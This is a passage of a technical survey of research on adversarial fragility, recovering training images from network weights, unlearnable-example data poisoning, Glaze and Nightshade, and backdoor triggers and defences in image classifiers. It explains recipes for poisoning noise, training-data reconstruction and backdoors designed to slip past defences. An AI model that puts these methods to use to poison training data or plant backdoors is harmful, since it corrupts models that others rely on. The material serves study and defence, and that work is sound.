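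Tsoy and Konstantinov prove that this lasts until the weights reach ordinary size. They extend this result to the end of training only for data in four clusters, with opposite clusters sharing a label, and the extension relies on an assumption about a four-neuron network that they checked by experiment. On the joined digits and photographs, they found some sign that long training makes the problem worse. Between the 64th and 256th pass through the data, the network's internal features became about 8 points less useful for recognising the photographs. This drop disappeared when they fitted the final classifier without regularization.

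### A robust network that training does not find

If a classifier depends on few directions, an attacker has few to try, but these theorems don't establish how far he has to move an input. Frei and colleagues study that distance for data in $k$ round clusters in $d$ dimensions. The cluster centres lie at distance $\sqrt{d}$ from the origin and are nearly perpendicular to one another, and all the points in a cluster share a label. Some two-layer network classifies almost every point in such data correctly, and the attacker must move the point by more than $\sqrt{d}/8$ to change its classification. But on every two-layer ReLU network that satisfies the KKT conditions, a shift of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ changes the classification of almost every point, as long as each class has a substantial share of the clusters.

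To put numbers on this, one needs to know what the trained network computes. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, derive it for exactly perpendicular centres $\mu_j$. Each neuron's weights line up with the average of one class's centres, and apart from a constant factor the network approaches

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\text{cars}} \mu_j \cdot x\Big) - \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\text{trucks}} \mu_j \cdot x\Big)$$

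where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the pictures have 10,000 pixels, and each of 200 car models and 200 truck models forms its own cluster. We ignore the scatter within clusters. Each centre has length $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$, so a typical pixel value is about 1 in size. For a picture of the first car model, the car sum is $100^2 = 10{,}000$ and the truck sum is 0.

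The attacker subtracts $1/400$ of every car centre from the picture and adds $1/400$ of every truck centre. Each subtraction lowers the car sum by 25, so the 200 subtractions reduce it to 5,000. The additions raise the truck sum to 5,000 too, so the score is now zero. A slightly larger change makes the network classify the picture as a truck.

That change consists of 400 perpendicular steps of length 0.25 each, so by Pythagoras its total length is $\sqrt{400} \times 0.25 = 5$, or about 0.05 per pixel. Its effect on the score is the sum of the effects of all 400 steps, but its length grows only with the square root of the number of steps.

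The robust network has one neuron per cluster, which computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(4\mu_j \cdot x/d - 2)$. The neuron outputs 2 on pictures from its own cluster and 0 on the others. The attacker's change lowers that 2 to 1.99 and leaves the other neurons at 0. He would have to shift the picture by at least 50, ten times as far as that change, to alter this network's answer. The theorem's figure of $\sqrt{d}/8$, here 12.5, is lower because it allows for scatter. Fooling a rule that copies the label of the nearest training example would also take a shift of order $\sqrt{d}$ if the clusters are tight.

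One likely reason training prefers the averaging network is that it needs much smaller weights. For a margin of 1 on every centre, its squared weights must total about 0.57, compared with about 800 for the robust network. Nearly all of the 800 comes from the 400 thresholds that keep each neuron at zero on other clusters' pictures. The comparison is only a rough guide, because a KKT point need not have the smallest possible weights.

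The attacker's change doesn't depend on which car the picture shows, so the same change makes the network classify every car as a truck, and its reverse makes it classify every truck as a car. Frei and colleagues prove that one direction (the car centres minus the truck centres) works against every network that satisfies the KKT conditions, whatever its width. An attacker who can estimate the centres from their own data therefore doesn't need the network's weights or a surrogate model.

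Using every feature would have protected a classifier on Shah and colleagues' synthetic data, because each example contained all the features. Here, each picture contains one feature, so the other 399 terms in the sums only give the attacker more ways to change the result.

These proofs assume severe conditions. With the full scatter that Frei and colleagues allow, their condition would require about 170 billion dimensions for 400 clusters. Li and colleagues need $d$ to grow at least as fast as $k^{10}$, and train only the first layer. The effect itself seems to need far fewer dimensions, since they observed averaging in an experiment with 10 clusters in 3,072 dimensions, where $k^{10}$ is ten billion. Different assumptions may also reverse the conclusion. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) cites a paper in which, according to its title, gradient flow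 "provably learns robust classifiers" for data much like these clusters.

Finer labels can remove the problem. Li and colleagues prove that if the labels name the cluster (the model of car, in the example), gradient descent learns the centres separately, and the resulting classifier withstands shifts of order $\sqrt{d}$. This robustness depends on the implicit bias of gradient descent as well as the labels, because the researchers also construct a fragile network that fits the finer labels perfectly. In their tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained on ten labels were more robust at a two-class task than networks trained on two.

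### Recovering training images from the weights

The KKT conditions also give an attacker who has the weights a way to recover the training data. One of the conditions is

$$\theta = \lambda_1 y_1 g_1 + \lambda_2 y_2 g_2 + \dots + \lambda_n y_n g_n, \qquad \text{with no } \lambda_i \text{ negative}$$

The gradient $g_i$ gives how much the score on example $x_i$ changes with each weight. The coefficient $\lambda_i$ is zero unless the example lies exactly on the margin. The trained weights are therefore a weighted sum of the gradients for the training examples that the network classifies least confidently. The attacker knows the weights and can search for images whose gradients combine to match them.

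Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, did this by starting from random noise and adjusting $m$ candidate images and their coefficients to minimise

$$\big\|\theta - (\lambda_1 y_1 g_1 + \dots + \lambda_m y_m g_m)\big\|^2 + \text{penalties}$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient for candidate image $i$. The penalties discourage negative coefficients and pixel values outside the valid range. The attacker does not need to know how many training images there were, as long as $m$ is at least twice that number and half of the candidates are in each class.

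They attacked a three-layer network trained to tell animals from vehicles on 500 CIFAR-10 images, and recovered dozens of the images, slightly noisy but easy to recognise. Each of the network's roughly 4.1 million weights supplies one equation, while the 500 images contain only 1.5 million unknown pixel values. As the theory predicts, the images that were reconstructed well lay on the margin. Reconstruction got harder as the training set grew, and convolutional networks were hard to attack. *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023) extended the method to networks with more than two classes and to other training losses.

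*No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) proves that for two-layer ReLU networks, the equations can have infinitely many solutions even when they outnumber the unknowns. As long as an image activates the same neurons, its contribution to the sum changes linearly with the image. One can therefore replace an image $x$ with two images, $x + \alpha\nu$ and $x - \beta\nu$, and split its coefficient between them so that the sum stays the same. If some direction $\nu$ is perpendicular to all the training images (as happens when certain pixels are always black), the replacement images can be arbitrarily far from the real ones.

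In an experiment, Refael and colleagues added a constant to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 training images and ran the attack without knowledge of the constant. With a shift of 0.5, the reconstructions vaguely resembled a few training images, and with a shift of 5, they failed entirely. The researchers suggest such a secret shift as a defence, but concede that an attacker might be able to infer the data's range from the model. An attacker looking for ordinary photographs already knows their pixel range, so the result mainly helps owners who can disguise their data before training.

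The two groups also disagree about the effect of long training. Haim and colleagues got better reconstructions from networks trained for longer, whereas Refael and colleagues prove that as a network approaches the KKT conditions, false solutions can lie further away. Both results can hold if knowing the pixel range rules out the distant false solutions.

Two papers from 2026 prove that reconstruction can work for other kinds of network. *Data Reconstruction* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces ReLU with a power of its input. With the first power, the equations determine only one weighted sum of the images, and with squares they determine only a matrix of second moments. With cubes or higher powers, they determine every image on the margin if the images are linearly independent, all have length 1, and the network has enough neurons. For cubes, that means at least $d(d+1)/2$ neurons,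 or 4.7 million for CIFAR-10 images, compared with 1,000 in each hidden layer in the original attack.

*Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2026) proves that an attacker can approximately recover the training data of networks in which only the last layer is trained. The attacker must know the random first layer and the starting weights. The proof applies only to activation functions with bounded output, which excludes ReLU.

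So neither proof contradicts the one for ReLU networks. Both also assume that every image has the same known length, which is a form of prior knowledge. This assumption rules out splitting one image into two, because a point on a sphere never lies between two other points on it. Even the perpendicular directions that help the defender can help an informed attacker. The guarantee of Tansley and colleagues holds for narrower networks if the attacker knows the smaller space that contains the data. In their experiments, the change in the first layer's weights during training revealed that space.

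According to *ImpMIA* (2025), all these reconstruction attacks are limited to simple models and at most a few thousand training examples. The paper uses the KKT equations for an easier task, deciding which images from a given pool were in the training set, with the pool providing the prior knowledge.

### Which assumptions fail for large models

Large language models violate most of the margin theorem's conditions. Their residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, break homogeneity. Developers usually train them with more elaborate methods than plain gradient descent. The theorem also requires the average loss to fall below $1/n$, which is impossible when the same words can continue in several ways. Even where the theorem applies, the remaining distance after $t$ steps can shrink as slowly as $1/\log t$. At that rate, halving the distance requires squaring the number of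 steps.

Recent proofs relax some of these conditions. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) extends the margin result to deep networks with residual connections, if they are close to homogeneous and separate the training data strongly enough. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) extends it to two training methods often used for large models, but its smoothness condition excludes ReLU networks. Changing the training objective also changes the bias. For logistic regression, a linear classifier, adversarial training converges to the direction with the largest margin under the worst allowed perturbation, and *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) proves that it converges faster than earlier work had shown.

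Frei and colleagues argue in two steps that training leads to networks that satisfy the KKT conditions, and that such networks are fragile. The results for deep networks and for Adam and Muon concern only the first step. The second step covers two-layer ReLU networks on clustered data.

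## Experiments that hide easy false cues in image training sets

The planted cue is easy to see in the joined pictures of digits and vehicles, but in unlearnable examples it is noise too faint to notice, usually changing each pixel by at most 8 of its 255 brightness steps. A network trained on such images learns to rely on the noise and does badly on clean photographs.

Most of this work is meant for data owners, not criminals. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a firm that collected over three billion pictures of faces for its recognition software without asking the people in them for consent. People who post photographs can't stop the copying, but they can first add noise to the photographs so that training on them is a waste of money. Papers in this field therefore often call the owner the defender and whoever trains the model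 the attacker. The owner is still poisoning data, though, and a saboteur who controlled a training set could use the same noise.

### Noise that lowers the training error

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) introduced the best-known kind of false cue, error-minimising noise, in *Unlearnable Examples*. If the noise has already brought a network's training error close to zero, gradient descent has little left to correct, so little pushes the network to learn anything else.

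Making the noise requires a surrogate network, which starts untrained. The owner trains it for a few steps on the images with their current noise. They then hold the weights fixed and adjust each image's noise to lower the error further, without exceeding the brightness limit. These two steps alternate until the error falls below a chosen threshold. In symbols, with $\delta_i$ for the noise on image $x_i$ and $\theta$ for the surrogate's weights, the owner solves

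$$\min_{\delta}\ \min_{\theta}\ \sum_i \text{error}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

In Yu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained on images with this noise classified 19.93% of clean test images correctly, compared with 94.69% for one trained on clean images. Random guessing among the ten classes would give 10%.

The opposite approach also works. Noise designed to maximise a trained network's error, as in an ordinary adversarial example, reduced accuracy to 6.25%. Even random noise can work if every image in a class gets the same pattern. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2022) reports that this lowers a ResNet-18's accuracy to about 10%, while the model still reaches about 90% when each image gets its own random noise. This suggests that the noise's effect depends on whether it predicts the label.

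### A cue that a linear model can read

Yu and colleagues looked for a property shared by the different attacks. They gave each noise pattern its image's label and fitted a linear classifier, which only computes weighted sums of pixels, to the noise alone. It fitted 100% of the patterns from four of the five attacks they tried and 91.5% from the fifth, but only 49.9% of clean CIFAR-10 images. Intentionally or not, all five attacks had produced a cue much easier to fit than the images themselves.

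This could have been a side effect, so the researchers next built noise with little else to learn from than classes that a linear classifier can easily separate. They gave each class a different corner of a high-dimensional cube and scattered random points around it. They turned each coordinate of a point into an 8-by-8 block of pixels, scaled the result down until it was barely visible, and added it to an image of the same class. A ResNet-18 trained on these images classified 13.54% of the clean test images correctly. Making the noise for CIFAR-10 took less than three seconds, compared with roughly an hour for the two older methods they timed.

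The blocks were essential. Without them, the noise was just as easy to separate, but networks trained with the usual random cropping and flipping still did well on clean images. So a hidden cue has to be simple and also survive whatever processing the images go through before training.

### Making the noise with a linear classifier

If a linear cue is enough, the owner shouldn't need a deep network to design it. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, use a linear classifier $f$ as the surrogate. They first train it briefly on the clean images, and then optimise the noise $\delta$ for each image $x$ with two aims:

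- The classifier should recognise the correct class $y$ from the noise alone. This makes the noise a shortcut.
- The classifier should find nothing useful in the altered picture $x-\delta$, and give all the classes equal probability. This hides the picture's real content.

The combined loss is

$$L = \lambda\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(\delta),\, y\big) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x-\delta),\, \text{uniform}\big)$$

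The cross-entropy CE is small when the classifier confidently gives the right answer, and the divergence KL is zero when its probabilities are all equal. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.9, so the first aim counts for more. Starting from random noise, the algorithm updates every pixel 30 times, each time by a small amount in the direction that lowers $L$, and caps any change at 8 brightness steps.

The owner publishes $x-\delta$, so the noise is subtracted. Suppose that the linear classifier scores a photograph of a car 2 points higher for "car" than for any other class. Noise with the same 2-point lead cancels this exactly, which satisfies the second aim. The first aim pushes the lead higher. If it reaches 5, the published picture scores 3 points lower for "car" than for the other classes. A network trained on many such pictures, all labelled "car", can learn to answer "car" when this score is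 low. On a clean photograph of a car the score is high, and the rule gives the wrong answer. (The two aims conflict once the lead passes 2, so Liu and colleagues' account of them as separate components of the noise is only a rough guide.)

A linear surrogate is enough because it doesn't have to resemble the network that someone later trains. That network only needs to be able to express the linear rule, and to prefer it to the harder task of recognising cars. Liu and colleagues tested five architectures, and these are the accuracies on clean test images, in percent:

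| Architecture | CIFAR-10, clean training | CIFAR-10, altered | ImageNet subset, clean training | ImageNet subset, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 92.11 | 12.77 | 66.00 | 2.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 89.54 | 20.32 | 71.20 | 2.26 |
| VGG-19 | 90.61 | 15.22 | 36.04 | 1.36 |
| DenseNet-121 | 93.51 | 17.70 | 76.98 | 3.14 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 91.94 | 14.05 | 71.26 | 2.20 |

The ImageNet subset has 100 classes, so random guessing would give 1% accuracy. All five architectures are convolutional, so the comparison is less varied than it looks.

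To check whether the networks were relying on the noise, the researchers added noise from randomly chosen training images to clean test images. The ResNet-18 predicted the noise's label 96.36% of the time, whatever the picture showed.

The linear method took 40.53 seconds to make the noise for CIFAR-10. Liu and colleagues contrast this with the slowest method they timed, robust error-minimising noise, which took more than 15 hours. The original error-minimising noise took about 27 minutes, and Yu and colleagues' synthetic noise took 2.5 seconds. The robust noise also gives some protection against adversarial training. When the network trained against perturbations of 2 brightness steps, its accuracy reached only 29% with the robust noise but recovered to 78% with the linear method.

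### Noise that a linear model cannot read

Is linearity really what makes these cues work? The autoregressive noise that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues designed in 2022 is a good test, because they built it for convolutional networks and not for linear ones. They fill the first two rows and columns with random values, then slide a 3-by-3 window across the image. Each new pixel is a weighted sum of the other eight in its window:

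$$\delta_t = \beta_1\delta_{t-1} + \beta_2\delta_{t-2} + \dots + \beta_8\delta_{t-8}$$

Each class has its own weights $\beta$ for each colour channel. Finally, the attacker discards the random border and scales the noise down. Two images of the same class get noise that looks different but follows the same rule. The method needs no surrogate model and no knowledge of the data, and the same ten sets of rules worked on three image collections. A ResNet-18 trained on the altered CIFAR-10 images had an accuracy of 11.75%.

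In a later paper, *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023), the same group fitted a linear classifier to this noise. It classified 39.58% of the patterns correctly, compared with the 53.88% it achieved on clean images. The formula partly explains this result. If a pattern obeys its class's rule, so does the same pattern with every sign reversed, and the random starting values make the two equally likely. Leaving aside constant terms, reversing the pattern's signs also reverses the sign of every linear score, so a linear classifier can get at most one of each such pair right.

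A small convolutional network can avoid this problem by sliding a filter with the weights $\beta_1$ to $\beta_8$ and $-1$ across the noise. The output is zero everywhere if the noise belongs to the class with those coefficients, and generally nonzero otherwise. The researchers set the weights of a three-layer network by hand to do this, and it classified the noise perfectly.

They conclude that "simple" describes effective noise better than "linearly separable" does. This seems right, but simplicity again depends on the learner. A linear model can't learn what a convolutional network can detect with one filter. The noise also worked on a vision transformer, which isn't convolutional in the usual sense. The transformer scored 19.66% with this noise, compared with about 41% with either error-minimising or error-maximising noise. One possible reason is that this transformer first cuts the image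 into 4-by-4 squares, each large enough to contain a whole 3-by-3 window.

Autoregressive noise also bears on a broader claim in Liu and colleagues' paper, that unlearnable examples work by making deep networks behave more like linear ones. As indirect evidence, they trained networks on half-altered data and attacked them with a method that takes a single step along the gradient, which works best on nearly linear models. With a step of one brightness level, accuracy fell by 44.4 points, against 28.0 points for a network trained only on clean images. All eight kinds of noise they tested made the drop larger, but autoregressive noise caused the second-largest increase even though no linear model can detect it. A likelier explanation is that a network trained to rely on very faint patterns becomes sensitive to faint changes in general, whether or not it has become more linear.

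### What the networks still learn

A network that scores 12% may have learned more about the photographs than its score suggests. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023) tested this with the method that Kirichenko and colleagues had applied to the joined images. They fitted a new final layer on 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, left the rest of the network unchanged, and took the best result from any point in training. A network with random weights reached 35.97%. Networks trained on error-maximising noise reached 69.99% and those trained on autoregressive noise reached 58.73%, but those trained on error-minimising noise reached only 39.56%.

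With some kinds of noise, the network still has usable features but ignores them, while error-minimising noise seems to prevent it from learning most of them. This difference matters to an owner who wants privacy and not just a bad model. It is less useful to someone who wants a good classifier, because a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on the same number of clean images (10%) scored 81.01% in the group's 2022 experiments.

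The noise is also much less effective when the model's task doesn't involve the original labels. Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, found that images with error-minimising noise remained useful for tasks such as segmentation, which divides a picture into regions. According to *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* (2023), contrastive learning, which trains a model by comparing images without labels, also extracts useful features from such data. We would expect both results if the noise works as a shortcut, because a cue for the label doesn't help a model that isn't trained to predict it.

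Ye and colleagues prefer a different explanation, based on how training proceeds. They measure how much the training loss can change when they slightly perturb the weights of one layer. For most kinds of unlearnable examples, the change is smaller than for clean data. They infer that the weights are stuck in a flat region where updates achieve little. The two explanations are compatible, because once a shortcut has driven the loss close to zero, further changes to the weights can reduce it only slightly. Error-maximising noise is an exception to the pattern they found, and may be better described as teaching the network real features under the wrong labels.

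### Clean images and simple countermeasures

The noise has little effect on overall accuracy unless nearly all the data carry it, which is its biggest practical limit. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a ResNet-18 scored 89.34% with noise on half of CIFAR-10 and 76.97% with noise on nine tenths. Accuracy fell to about 13% only when every image carried the noise. The joined images showed the same contrast between a cue that always predicts the label and one with a few exceptions.

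Liu and colleagues explain this with a short calculation. Let $\alpha$ be the altered share of the data, $\eta$ the size of a training step, and $g$ the gradient of the loss on the clean images. If the altered images pull the weights in a direction perpendicular to $g$, one step changes the clean loss by

$$-\eta\,(1-\alpha)\,\|g\|^2$$

Under this assumption, the altered images slow down learning from the clean ones but don't undo it. The assumption fails early in training, when the two gradients point in similar directions, but becomes roughly true within ten passes through the data. The researchers measured this on networks trained entirely on altered images, so it only indirectly supports the assumption for a mix of clean and altered images. Altered images can also do some harm. In the 2022 experiments, a network trained on only the clean 5% of CIFAR-10 scored 74.97%, but adding the other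 95% with autoregressive noise reduced this to 62.69%.

However, an owner may not care about the model's overall accuracy. Yu and colleagues altered the photographs of 50 people in a collection of 10,575 people's faces. A network trained on the collection recognised those 50 in only 13.6% of their clean test photographs, compared with over 80% for everyone else. This works because the network never saw an unaltered picture of those 50 people during training. Someone whose old photographs are already online would presumably get much less protection.

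People who train on scraped images can also try to destroy the cue. The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images in Liu and colleagues' tests, rounded to whole percentages. The last column shows results for networks trained against perturbations of 4 brightness steps.

| Noise in the training images | Usual training | With greyscale conversion | With heavy JPEG compression | Adversarial training |
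|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 89 | 84 | 86 |
| Error-minimising | 25 | 89 | 81 | 86 |
| Yu and colleagues' synthetic noise | 24 | 83 | 79 | 85 |
| Autoregressive | 18 | 38 | 83 | 73 |
| Perturbation-Induced Linearization | 13 | 17 | 77 | 83 |

Greyscale conversion cancels error-minimising noise completely, probably because that noise relies on differences between colour channels. The newest method still works after greyscale conversion, but like the others it loses most of its effect under heavy compression or adversarial training.

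A simple cue is also easy to find and remove. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023) fit a linear classifier to the published images, removed the component of each image along the classifier's directions, and trained a deep network on the resulting images. This raised accuracy from 14.49% to 89.98% when all the images in a class shared the same error-minimising noise, and from 25.75% to 87.99% on Yu and colleagues' synthetic noise. As expected, it did not raise accuracy on autoregressive noise.

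Even someone who can't remove the noise can often detect it. Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023), in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, train a very simple model on the published images and flag the dataset if the model fits more than 70% of them. A linear model fits 46.53% of clean CIFAR-10 images, but 99.99% of those with error-minimising noise. The linear model is less reliable on CIFAR-100, where it fits only 40.25% of the images with robust error-minimising noise, compared with 31.71% of clean images. A two-layer network detected every kind of noise they tried on both datasets.

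They also tested mixed data with a second method, which trains a network on images with a large change in brightness. It detected all five kinds of noise when 60% of the images were altered, but only two at 40%. Missed detections at 40% hardly help an owner who wants to ruin the whole model, because the noise does little damage at that level. They may help someone who protects only their own pictures, because these tests judge a data set as a whole and would be unlikely to detect altered images of 50 people among 10,575.

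### Glaze and Nightshade

Unlearnable examples have mostly remained a laboratory method. According to Huang and colleagues' project page, users first need noise generated from a public data set, and an app is only planned. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023) think wide use is unlikely, partly because an owner can't change a photograph after others have copied it, so today's noise would have to withstand every future countermeasure.

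Artists have two related tools, Glaze and Nightshade, which researchers at the University of Chicago released as free programs. Both target text-to-image models, which produce pictures from written descriptions. *SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 works on keeping data out of models, classes both tools as "feature collision" and not as shortcuts. That label doesn't settle whether they work differently from shortcuts, because the survey reserves "shortcut" for noise made without gradients and so puts error-minimising noise in another category too. The tools' optimisation objectives are better evidence of how they work.

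Glaze chooses a public style unlike the artist's own and makes a version of the artwork in that style. It then slightly adjusts the original's pixels until a trained image encoder (a network that turns pictures into lists of numbers) gives the original nearly the same numbers as the restyled version. People still see the artist's style, but a model that trains on the picture learns to connect the artist's name with the other style. Nightshade also matches one image's numbers to another's, a technique called feature collision, but it targets particular prompts so that the model learns the wrong content for them.

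Glaze and Nightshade therefore work differently from shortcuts, which give a network such an easy way to predict the correct label that it ignores the picture's content. The two tools make the network learn false content, and they don't need a cue that is easier to learn than the real one. They depend on different encoders misreading a picture in the same way, which makes them closer to adversarial examples that transfer between models.

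They share one weakness with unlearnable examples, since cleaning up images before training can remove or weaken the protective noise, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Artists usually can't find out which of their pictures a company trained on or how it processed them first, so it is hard to establish how much protection they get.

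## Experiments on how fast and at what frequency image triggers are learned

Unlearnable noise has to cover nearly every training image, but a backdoor needs far fewer altered images because the network can learn the trigger alongside the real features. It usually learns the trigger first, and several defences rely on this.

### The head start of poisoned images

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks in turn. They trained a small image network on each version and tracked the training loss separately for clean and poisoned images. In all nine cases, the loss fell faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones during the first few passes through the data, and in six it was almost zero after two passes. The three slower attacks were SIG, which overlays a sine wave on the image and leaves the label correct, and two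 attacks that manipulate the network's internal features. Attacks were generally learned faster when they had higher success rates or poisoned more of the data.

The comparison is a little unfair because the clean images cover ten classes and include some difficult pictures, which keep their average loss high, whereas the poisoned images share a trigger and usually a label. Li and colleagues don't find the result very surprising.

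In *BackdoorBench*, a benchmark of 20 attacks and 32 defences, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause in the gradients. For each weight, they divided the squared mean of the gradient across examples by its variance. The ratio is high when the gradients from different examples would change the weight in a similar way. It was much higher for poisoned images than for clean ones, especially early in training, presumably because the poisoned images all have the same target label. Poisoned images also had larger individual gradients. At a poison fraction of 0.1%, however, there were too few poisoned images to dominate the updates.

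Wu and colleagues also found exceptions. BadNets, one of the oldest attacks, puts a small patch on the image. In some of their runs, the loss fell more slowly on BadNets images than on clean ones, though the backdoor worked well by the end of training. They suspect the cause is data augmentation, the random changes (such as crops and flips) that developers make to images during training, because a small patch may not survive them. Li and colleagues had switched augmentation off for their attacks because it weakens backdoors, and BadNets was among the fast ones in their test. The two results are compatible if augmentation is the cause. But most developers use augmentation on images, so the nine-out-of-nine result probably overstates how reliably models learn backdoors faster than clean images in practice.

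### Turning the head start into a defence

Li and colleagues explain why a defender cannot simply wait a few passes and delete the images with the lowest loss. The loss on poisoned images drops quickly on average, but some of them still have a high loss at that point, and a few of the attacks work with only 50 or 100 poisoned images. If the defender waits longer, many clean images also have a low loss.

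Their own defence first widens the gap. For an image with loss $\ell$, the network minimises

$$\mathrm{sign}(\ell - \gamma)\cdot \ell, \qquad \gamma = 0.5$$

A loss of 0.5 means that the network gives the image's label a probability of about 61%. When an image's loss falls below 0.5, the sign of the loss flips, so training pushes it back up. Clean images therefore stay near the threshold, while poisoned images tend to fall below it because their loss drops so quickly. The defender then sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss. In the second stage, the defender trains the network normally on the other 99% and trains it to get the 1% wrong. The 1% need not include every poisoned image. Because the poisoned images share a target label, unlearning a small sample of them can break the link between trigger and label for the rest. Li and colleagues report that 1% was enough even when half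 of the data was poisoned.

The method depends on catching poison in that 1%, and less poison can be harder to catch. Wu and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 against an attack that leaves labels correct. When 10% of the training images were poisoned, all 500 images set aside were poisoned. When 5% were poisoned, none of the 500 were, so the second stage made the network unlearn good images and left the backdoor in place. One likely reason for this sharp change is that the attack can only poison images from the target class, which makes up 10% of CIFAR-10. At 10%, the trigger therefore predicts the label perfectly and the network gets no clean images of that class, as in the joined images of digits and vehicles, whereas at 5% half the class is still clean.

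*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this defence also reduced a network's accuracy when there was no attack, from 91.19% to 70.35% on unpoisoned CIFAR-10.

### A decoy branch

Zhu and colleagues keep all the training data and add a decoy branch to the network to learn the backdoor in place of the main branch. The decoy is only two or three layers deep and runs straight from the input to the final classifier. Early in training, it learns more of the backdoor and less of the real task than the main branch does.

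To see why, Zhu and colleagues compared the gradients reaching the two branches' outputs. At the start these were about equal. Over the first six passes, the decoy's gradient on poisoned images grew to more than 20 times the main branch's for BadNets and more than 1,000 times for SIG, while on clean images the two stayed equal. They attribute this to simplicity bias, amplified by a component of the decoy that concentrates on small regions of the image. But some of the gap arises because the network averages the two branches' probabilities, which makes each branch's gradient roughly proportional to the probability it already gives the label. If the decoy gives the target label 50% and the main branch gives it 1%, the decoy's gradient is already about 20 times larger. The ratios therefore greatly exaggerate the decoy's initial advantage, though it must have had some advantage on the poisoned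 images for the gap to open.

The advantage doesn't last. Without further measures, the main branch learns the backdoor too, and BadNets still succeeded 99.91% of the time. Zhu and colleagues therefore add terms to the training loss that push the branches towards different features and different predictions for the same image, and that keep the decoy close to what it learned earlier. They also weight each branch's prediction by its uncertainty, so that the main branch can learn the easy clean images that the decoy learned first. They discard the decoy after training.

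On a ResNet-18 under ten attacks, this cut the average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 94.54% to 0.44%, while clean accuracy fell only from 94.50% to 93.44%. In the same test, Li and colleagues' defence left an attack success rate of 28.22% and a clean accuracy of 83.65%.

A success rate near zero means triggered images no longer get the attacker's label. They may still get a wrong one, because the training loss rewards the main branch for disagreeing with the decoy, not for being right. In the one poisoned image that Zhu and colleagues examine in detail, the main branch assigned almost all its probability to a class that was neither the target nor the correct answer. That might be enough for an attacker who only wants a stop sign to be misread. *BackdoorBench* also measures how often triggered images get their true label, but Zhu and colleagues report only the success rate and the clean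 accuracy.

The size of the decoy also greatly affects how well complicated triggers work. WaNet warps the whole image slightly, and Dynamic gives each image its own trigger. With the standard two-block decoy, their success rates were 1.33% and 1.06%. With one block they were 81.71% and 86.34%, and with three blocks 80.41% and 65.16%. Zhu and colleagues suggest adjusting the decoy when new attacks appear, but a defender who doesn't know whether the data are poisoned can't measure the attack's success rate to guide the adjustment.

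### The price of a trigger that is harder to learn

A trigger that the network learned slowly would get past all of these defences. Li and colleagues argue that attackers can't afford one, because a trigger that is hard to learn either works less often or needs much more poison. (Khaddaj and colleagues' defence, which looks for the strongest feature in the data, leaves the attacker with a similar choice.)

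The experiments mostly support this. When the attacker leaves labels correct, the real features already predict the label, so the model can fit it without learning the trigger. Zhu and colleagues tried two such attacks on CIFAR-10. With triggers on 10% of the target class, the attacks succeeded 48.18% and 1.78% of the time. With triggers on half the class, the rates were 70.50% and 95.44%. WaNet and Dynamic, which came closest to defeating the decoy, require the attacker to alter more than the poisoned images. He must also put triggers on images that keep their true labels, equal to 20% of the training set for WaNet and 10% for Dynamic. With a poison fraction of 10%, he alters 30% or 20% of the data in total.

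An attacker could instead try to optimise a trigger so that the model learns it slowly. Zhu and colleagues tested this against their own defence. They trained a surrogate model and adjusted faint noise on each poisoned image, by at most 8 brightness steps, to keep the surrogate as uncertain as possible about the image. The resulting backdoor worked 99.99% of the time without a defence and never worked with the decoy. A second version, which made the images hard for the surrogate's decoy branch in particular, succeeded 0.01% of the time. In the new training run, the decoy again learned the poisoned images first. The noise was hard to learn for one surrogate at one stage of its training, but not for a network with different random starting weights. This is somewhat reassuring for defenders, although the surrogate optimisation was short (ten passes, with three small steps per image), and a more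 determined attacker could optimise against many training runs at once.

Poisoning less of the training data is the easier way to hide an attack. Wu and colleagues found that, without a defence, attacks nearly always became more successful as the poisoned fraction increased. When a defence fine-tuned the model on clean images, success rose with the poisoned fraction at first and then fell sharply, because a heavily poisoned model differs more from a clean one and is easier to repair. The best fraction for the attacker therefore depends on the defence, which the attacker may know nothing about.

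### High image frequencies in common triggers

Triggers also differ in image frequency, which is a property of the picture and separate from the function frequency in spectral bias. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (Zeng, Park et al., 2021) broke images down into cosine patterns, from slowly varying to rapidly varying, as JPEG compression does. In natural photographs the slow patterns dominate. All the triggers the paper examined added unusually strong fast patterns. A pasted patch adds them because it has sharp edges, and blending two unrelated pictures adds them because it makes neighbouring pixels differ more.

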